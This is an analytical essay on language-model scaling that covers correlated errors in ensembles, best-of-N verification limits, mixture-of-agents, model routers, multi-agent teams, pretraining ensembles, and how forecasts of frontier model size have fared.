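Using models from different companies should make errors more independent, but by less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%,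 compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Voting may therefore improve an ensemble of the best available models less than an ensemble of weaker ones.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts every model, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong. In Li's quiz of obscure facts, which wasn't multiple choice, independently trained models almost never gave the same wrong answer. But tempting options still make a vote less accurate, whatever makes them tempting.

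*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a vote among models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common label among 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0%, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the same models would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent.

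On two further datasets, the panel was less accurate than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even when these methods had access to the right answers.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. An "error" on one of these pairs may only mean siding with a large minority. Including these pairs may have raised the correlation. He found that shared difficulty explained a small part of the gap, but he measured difficulty by human disagreement, which can miss what is difficult for models.

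*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that most error correlations between open-weight models from different families fall between 0.24 and 0.85, measured on a hidden score behind each vote. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would cut the error rate from 20% to about 4% at the low end of that range, but only to 18% at the high end.

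### Finding an answer and selecting it

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will probably solve it at least once in many attempts. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 56% after 16 attempts and over 99% after 100. But a user needs one answer, so the system must choose among the attempts. If a particular wrong answer appears in 10% of attempts, a vote will usually pick it, and more attempts make this more likely.

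*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage (the share of problems for which at least one sample is right) minus the share for which the system returns a right answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), 16 samples included a right answer for 68.9% of a set of hard problems, but a voting method returned a right answer for only 38.0%. Going from 8 to 16 samples widened the gap from 22 to 31 percentage points. Right answers were hardest to pick out when they were rare. When only one sample was right, voting found it 5% of the time, and choosing the sample that a checker scored highest found it 15% of the time.

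The second method is known as best-of-N, and it depends on how good the checker is. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is right is

p × τ ÷ (p × τ + (1 − p) × f)

With the model that is right 5% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, success can't rise above 49%. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the limit is 98%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds the same general pattern, in which an imperfect checker behaves almost like a perfect one when there are few samples, but the system reaches a limit as the number grows. Asking the checker about the same answer several times doesn't necessarily help, because it tends to repeat its verdict.

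Coverage is therefore a fair guide to performance only where answers can be checked reliably, as with a formal proof or a program that has thorough tests, and most everyday requests have no such check.

Developers still sell parallel attempts as a premium service. Google's Gemini Deep Think explores several lines of thought at once before it answers, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same question and compares their work. If all the attempts use the same weights, these modes cost more per answer but don't need a larger model.

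### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A language model can also combine several answers by reading them and writing a new one. This works for requests such as essays, where a vote is impossible because no two answers match exactly. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that arranges models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the layer before. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

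The result seemed to show that combining different models helps. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the mixture with six samples from its strongest member. In both versions, the same 110-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the final answer.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Weakest of the six models alone | 25.4 |
| Strongest of the six models alone (WizardLM-2-8x22B) | 53.1 |
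| Mixture of all six | 59.1 |
| Six samples from the strongest | 65.7 |

The single-model version scored 6.6 points higher and needed two models in memory instead of six. Another language model judges this test by comparing answers, so the scores reflect that model's preferences as well as the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues therefore also used three tests with definite answers, with three small models, each specialized in one of the tests.

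| | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six samples from the best model, which also combines them | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist model. In over 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that the quality and diversity of the answers both helped, but quality mattered more. Adding a weaker model to an ensemble usually hurts more by lowering quality than it helps by increasing diversity.

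The comparison favors resampling in one respect, because Li and colleagues chose the model for each test after seeing which one did best. A real system would have to identify the right specialist for each request. When they combined the three kinds of question into one task, two of the mixtures scored slightly higher than the single-model version, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

### Model routers

A model router chooses which model handles each request. Suppose a service has a dense model with 20 billion parameters and another with 200 billion, and the router sends 80% of requests to the smaller one. The average request then uses 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200, or 56 billion parameters per token, 72% fewer than if every request went to the larger model. But the service has to keep both models in memory, a total of 220 billion parameters, which is 10% more than the larger model alone.

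For a large sparse model, the savings also depend on traffic. By the earlier calculation, K3 costs $0.24 per million output tokens with 1,000 simultaneous requests and $1.98 with 100. A router that diverted 900 of the 1,000 requests to a smaller model would cut the cost of running K3 by only about 17%, because the server would still have to read nearly as many weights for far fewer users. A service with tens of thousands of simultaneous requests that diverted the same share would save close to 90%.

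OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a fast model for most requests, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. A single parameter count can't describe the size of a product that contains several models.

A router can't solve a problem that none of its models can solve, so it doesn't remove the need for a large model. It does let a developer use that model only for requests that justify the expense, which makes a larger model easier to afford.

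### Agents that divide a task

A team of agents can split up work that every model in an ensemble would repeat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. Centralized teams had an agent in charge, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches. The comparison covered 260 combinations of model, team and task.

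| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Change with the best kind | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

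Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the regulatory filings and a third estimates the effect on operations. It is harder to divide the work of crafting an object in Minecraft, which a single agent did in three steps by looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

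Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The office tasks don't fit this rule, because a single agent succeeded on 63% of them and the best team still did slightly better. The formula behind the threshold explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, although it picked the best design in 87% of such cases. The software and command-line results are less certain, because the study tested each combination on only 20 tasks.

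Teams also used more tokens than one agent, from 58% more for independent teams to 515% more for hybrid ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it matched total tokens, and it suggests that some of the gains came from extra computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required several linked facts, for example when the model needs the answer to one lookup to know what to look up next. With budgets too small for useful reasoning, some teams did better than the single agent. With larger budgets, the single agent matched or beat every team, within the margin of error.

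They also argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that uses everything in its context perfectly can't do worse than a team working from messages. An agent's message summarizes what that agent has read and worked out, and a summary can't contain more information about the answer than its source. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so teams can still do better when each agent reads a shorter, cleaner part.

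Larger teams of agents have more coordination overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications together. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while the total kept growing.

The agents in a team can all run on one set of weights, but each needs its own KV cache for the text it has read. Multi-agent systems therefore increase demand for computation and cache memory more than demand for parameters. As these systems spread, developers have a reason to limit active parameters, because cheaper tokens make large teams more affordable.

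### Ensembles in pretraining

Ensembles can also change how developers use a training budget when they run short of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that repeating data and adding parameters both eventually become harmful under the standard recipe. It also compared a single model of increasing size with an ensemble, using the same 200 million tokens of text.

The team first fixed the standard recipe. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, and the number of passes and the learning rate adjusted for each size, larger models kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The losses followed the curve

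loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this curve, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

The ensemble consisted of 300-million-parameter models trained separately on the same text. They differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. The team predicted each next token by averaging the models' scores for every candidate. The loss again fell towards a limit as the number of models grew, but the limit was lower.

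| Training method, 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model, standard recipe | 3.75 |
| Best single 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models (extrapolated) | 3.34 |
| The same, with training settings chosen for large ensembles (extrapolated) | 3.27 |
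| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beats the predicted limit for a single model. One explanation is that a text contains many patterns that help predict it, and a single model learns only some of them. Models with different random starts learn different patterns, so their average uses more of them. This explanation also fits the finding that each member of a large ensemble should overfit more than a model used alone, with about twice as many passes over the training text and half the weight decay.

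The models in an ensemble can't be too small, however. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large model. The best results came from increasing both the size and the number of models.

Running an ensemble of eight models takes about eight times the compute of running one, because every token has to pass through all eight. The team therefore distilled the ensemble into a single model. The eight models had 2.4 billion parameters in total and a loss of 3.32. The team used them to generate new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. This model had a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size without needing the extra parameters after training.

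Besides achieving lower loss, the best ensemble averaged 9 percentage points higher than the best standard model on three simple tests of science and common sense. In another experiment, the team gave Llama 3.2 3B extra training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight separately trained copies together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 35.8% for one copy. A single copy trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

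#### Whether this applies at frontier scale

These experiments are very small. The largest dataset for training from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on nearly ten thousand times as many. The team estimates that the standard recipe would need about five times as many tokens to match its combined method, and that this advantage would persist with more data, but that estimate rests on extrapolating several fitted curves one after another.

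Later work has built on the method. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that using ensembles together with rephrased copies of the training text gives larger gains than using either alone. *q0* (2026) saves several versions of a model during a single training run and combines them, which avoids the compute needed for separate runs.

Neither shows when a developer with a limited budget should train a second model instead of a larger one. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to answer this. They trained models with 30 million to 398 million parameters on 25 million to 400 million tokens, then tested the resulting recipe at up to 12 times the compute used to fit the law. With 100 million tokens of text, an earlier recipe without ensembles never got the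 loss below 3.35, however much compute it used. The new recipe brought the loss below 3.20 and was still improving at the largest budget.

In their results, the best model size and number of passes rise quickly with compute and then almost level off, and nearly all further compute goes into more models. They give a rule of thumb for the budget at which a second model starts to pay:

compute ≈ 14,000 × U^1.9

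where U is the number of unique training tokens. For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, it is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 300 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. A developer with only a trillion unique tokens would reach the threshold at about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the Grok 3 estimate. Both figures extend the rule thousands of times beyond the data behind it. Taken at face value, they mean that a shortage of general web text won't soon make ensembles a better use of compute than a larger model, but that ensembles could pay much earlier in fields where good text is scarce.

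## Forecasts of model size and how they have fared

Predictions of model size are hard to score because most of the models they cover have no published size, and few forecasters said whether they meant total or active parameters. When forecasters didn't say, readers usually assume they meant total parameters.

### Altman in 2023

A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the industry was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", as Meyer (2023) reported for Fortune. He said developers would improve models in other ways. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters*, he compared the interest in parameter counts to the race for higher chip clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Today's phone chips are far more powerful than the processors of that period, and hardly anyone asks about their clock speed.

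Altman also hedged, saying that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending*. That makes his prediction almost impossible to get wrong. If it meant that OpenAI's next models would be no larger than GPT-4, it probably held for nearly two years, until GPT-4.5. His claim about other ways of improving models did better, since reasoning gave the small o3-mini a large lead over GPT-4.5 in mathematics.

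VentureBeat suggested that a shortage of GPUs might explain the remarks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, thought the reason was technical and that developers "may have made models larger than necessary". The Chinchilla results support Gomez's view, but a GPU shortage would also have given OpenAI a reason to avoid larger models, so both explanations could be right.

Altman has since sounded more enthusiastic about scaling. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports a talk at Stanford in which he said that the data clearly supports continued scaling. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, because developers can scale up training data or computation without adding parameters.

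### Erdil in December 2024

Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release.

The 80% forecast can't be settled without sizes for GPT-4 and its successors. Grok 3 is larger than GPT-4 if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters and the rumoured 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 are both right, and GPT-4.5 is probably larger too. It is much less clear whether GPT-5 and Claude 4, which Erdil named as examples of the new generation, are larger. Based on scores on Li's quiz of obscure facts, two later models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, are estimated to have 1.1 trillion parameters each, and GPT-4 only about 620 billion. The newer models are therefore larger by this measure, although 1.1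 trillion is below GPT-4's rumoured size. Erdil was probably right that models would stop shrinking, but it is still unknown whether "most" of the new ones are larger than GPT-4.

The 60% forecast runs until 2028. Tenfold growth in three years is about 2.15-fold growth a year, and open-weight models have recently grown faster than that, from Kimi K2's 1 trillion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in twelve months. But they were catching up with closed models that may already have been larger. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion would require a 30-trillion-parameter model. The semiconductor research firm TechInsights (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Even if that estimate is right, Mythos 5 is only about three times the size of Grok 3. The probability of less than tenfold growth now looks somewhat higher than 60%.

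Erdil also calculated that 2024 hardware could serve a model with around 100 trillion parameters at $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. A 10,000-token answer would then cost $30 and take between 8 and 17 minutes. That approaches the cost of hiring a person, so he guessed that in the long run most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

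He told readers not to put much weight on this forecast, but it has held up well so far. Kimi K3 and Grok 4 are in the range, and so are Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 (4.7 trillion) and TechInsights' figure for Mythos. It was a fairly safe guess, though, because the range is wide and GPT-4 was probably already in it.

### Omdia's 5% a year

The market research firm Omdia claims that parameter counts in frontier models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported these figures in April, and Omdia gave them in its own announcement, *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), in May. The announcement doesn't list the models or explain the calculation.

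Earlier remarks by Alexander Harrowell, the Omdia analyst quoted in the announcement, give a clue to the baseline. UKTIN's *Omdia*, a summary of one of the firm's chip forecasts, quotes him as saying that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021. Google published Switch Transformer, with its 1.6 trillion parameters, in that month. The hundredfold rise points the same way. The largest well-known language model of 2019 was Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, and a hundred times that is more than a trillion. (If Omdia started from OpenAI's GPT-2 instead, with 1.5 billion, GPT-3 would be large enough.)

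The choice of baseline can be tested by calculating the annual growth from January 2021 to April 2026 for two starting points and two end points:

| Largest model in January 2021 | Growth to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Growth to 3 trillion (Grok 4, according to Musk) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, 1.6 trillion (sparse) | 0% a year | 13% a year |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (dense) | 52% a year | 72% a year |

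Only the sparse baseline, a trillion-parameter model from 2021, gives a figure close to 5%. Omdia very probably used it to get its low number, though the firm hasn't confirmed this.

On that baseline, 5% is a fair figure for the largest published total parameter count but a poor one for the models people used, because Switch Transformer was a research project that Google never offered as a product comparable to GPT-3. Five years later, developers were selling access to models of that size. The figure was also out of date two months after Omdia's announcement, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which is 75% larger than Switch Transformer.

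Harrowell hasn't always used the same baseline. *Generative AI At The Cutting Edge* (Harrowell, 2024), a white paper for a chip maker, put GPT-4 at around 1 trillion parameters, which would make it smaller than Switch Transformer. In a later e-book, Harrowell wrote that no larger model had appeared since GPT-4 in 2023. The e-book cites a report from July 2025, five months after GPT-4.5 came out, so the claim was probably already wrong when it was written.

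Omdia attributes the slow growth to AI agents now getting much of their performance from using tools, which run on cheap ordinary processors instead of expensive GPUs. This may matter now, but it can't explain a plateau that supposedly began in 2021, before such agents were widely used. The Chinchilla results and the cost of serving millions of users better explain the early years.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using Epoch AI's database, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but this probably understates the real growth because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish theirs. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, kept rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it grows about fivefold a year for frontier language models. Under the Chinchilla rule, that would call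 for a dense model about 2.2 times as large each year. Developers have not increased active parameters that quickly, at least in the models whose sizes they disclose.

### Moonshot and xAI

The best evidence of renewed growth comes from developers who have said they want larger models and then built them. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes the model as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and says its new architecture should scale well beyond a trillion parameters. The released model is nearly three times the size of its predecessor. Moonshot gives no target for its next model, so there is no specific forecast to check yet.

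xAI has set much larger targets. In August 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). In November he gave its size as 6 trillion parameters, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* gave the launch date as early 2026. xAI has also announced a training run for a model with 10 trillion parameters.

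The models that xAI has since reported training are much smaller:

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Grok V9-Medium | 1.5 trillion | Training finished |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | Due to finish pretraining that week |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | In reinforcement learning, unreleased |

The June figure comes from Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), which adds that the new model was about three times as large as the one xAI's customers were then using. That puts the older model at around 500 billion parameters, a sixth of the size Musk had given for Grok 4. If both of his figures are right, xAI moved its customers to a much smaller model before it began increasing model size again. Grok 4.8 is still smaller than Grok 4, at the 2.5 trillion parameters Musk gave in September according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok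 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

By late November 2026, there was no public report that either the 6-trillion or the 10-trillion run had finished. Musk's newest forecast, made on 10 November, is that Grok 5 should beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). This forecast is about performance, so it could come true whatever Grok 5's size. Musk's earlier statements were wrong twice about release dates. Their forecasts of size are unfulfilled but not refuted, since a 6-trillion-parameter model could still appear in 2027.

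### Data, methods and efficiency

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, is the best-known researcher to argue that the old way of scaling is reaching its limits. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that in late 2024 he named limited training data as a key constraint. That December, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

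These claims are about data and the returns on scale in general, and they don't forecast parameter counts. The scaling-law calculations showed that a shortage of text can even favor larger models, so Sutskever could be right about data while parameter counts keep rising.

The data shortage is not yet confirmed. The *AI Index Report 2026* cites Epoch AI projections that high-quality text could run out between 2026 and 2032. The report finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training 5 to 10 times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Altman said in June 2024 that there was enough data for the next generation of models but that later progress would need better data and more efficient learning.

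Stanford HAI also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits this to pruning, deduplicating and curating the training data. As with other small models that caught up, these results are weak evidence of how many facts the model knows.

The trade magazine R&D World suggested that Grok 5 could be the peak of "naïve scaling". xAI's experience in 2026 partly fits that view, but a delayed model is weak evidence against large models, especially since the company was rewriting much of its training software at the same time.

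### What would change the outlook

At 4 bits per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs at least 5 TB of memory for its weights. That is more than a server with eight GB300 chips has, but less than a quarter of the memory in a 72-chip rack. A 100-trillion-parameter model would need three such racks just to hold its weights. If Nesov is right that practical model size follows the memory of a scale-up domain, models could double in size nearly three more times beyond Kimi K3 before their weights filled half the memory of a 2026 rack.

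Developers may find it harder to get enough racks than to fit a model into one. TechInsights listed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI chips, among the industry's main worries in spring 2026. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. If both trends continued, the share of new chips used by the largest training runs would double every year, leaving less for serving the models. That would give developers a strong reason to limit active parameters.

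GPT-4.5 showed that few customers will pay $150 per million output tokens when a cheaper model does most jobs just as well. Agents make the problem worse because they use so many tokens. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) describes an agent service from Musk's company with roughly 800,000 weekly users paying about $30 to $200 a month. After the company cut their usage limits, Musk wrote on 1 November that serving them had cost too much relative to revenue. The service was one of the fastest-growing AI products of the year, so high demand alone doesn't pay for a bigger model.

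Anthropic gets around this by selling an expensive model alongside a cheaper one. It recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and keeps the newer Fable 5.2 for especially demanding tasks, according to IBTimes UK. However, the extra performance can be small. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum reasoning setting, and ties with OpenAI's newest models one step below it. In the graphs OpenAI published, its models reached most scores at a much lower price than Anthropic's, though OpenAI chose which graphs to show. None of these models has a published size, but if customers see little difference between the top models, the most expensive one becomes harder to sell and a larger one becomes harder to justify.

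As long as reinforcement learning brings large gains for little money, developers can improve a model without enlarging it. This stage of training has also become a common cause of delay. Musk said that Grok 4.7 was late, and IT之家 gives a likely reason: xAI had penalized long replies too heavily during reinforcement learning, so the model gave up on hard problems too early and didn't check its work properly. Grok 4.8 was due to enter this stage in mid-September and was still in it on 10 November, when Musk called it "not yet incredible". Another trillion parameters would have fixed neither problem and would have slowed each training run.

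The incentive would reverse if reinforcement learning stopped improving models at current sizes. In reinforcement learning, models learn only from problems they sometimes solve, so developers who had run out of such problems would have a reason to pretrain a larger model, even at a higher price per token.
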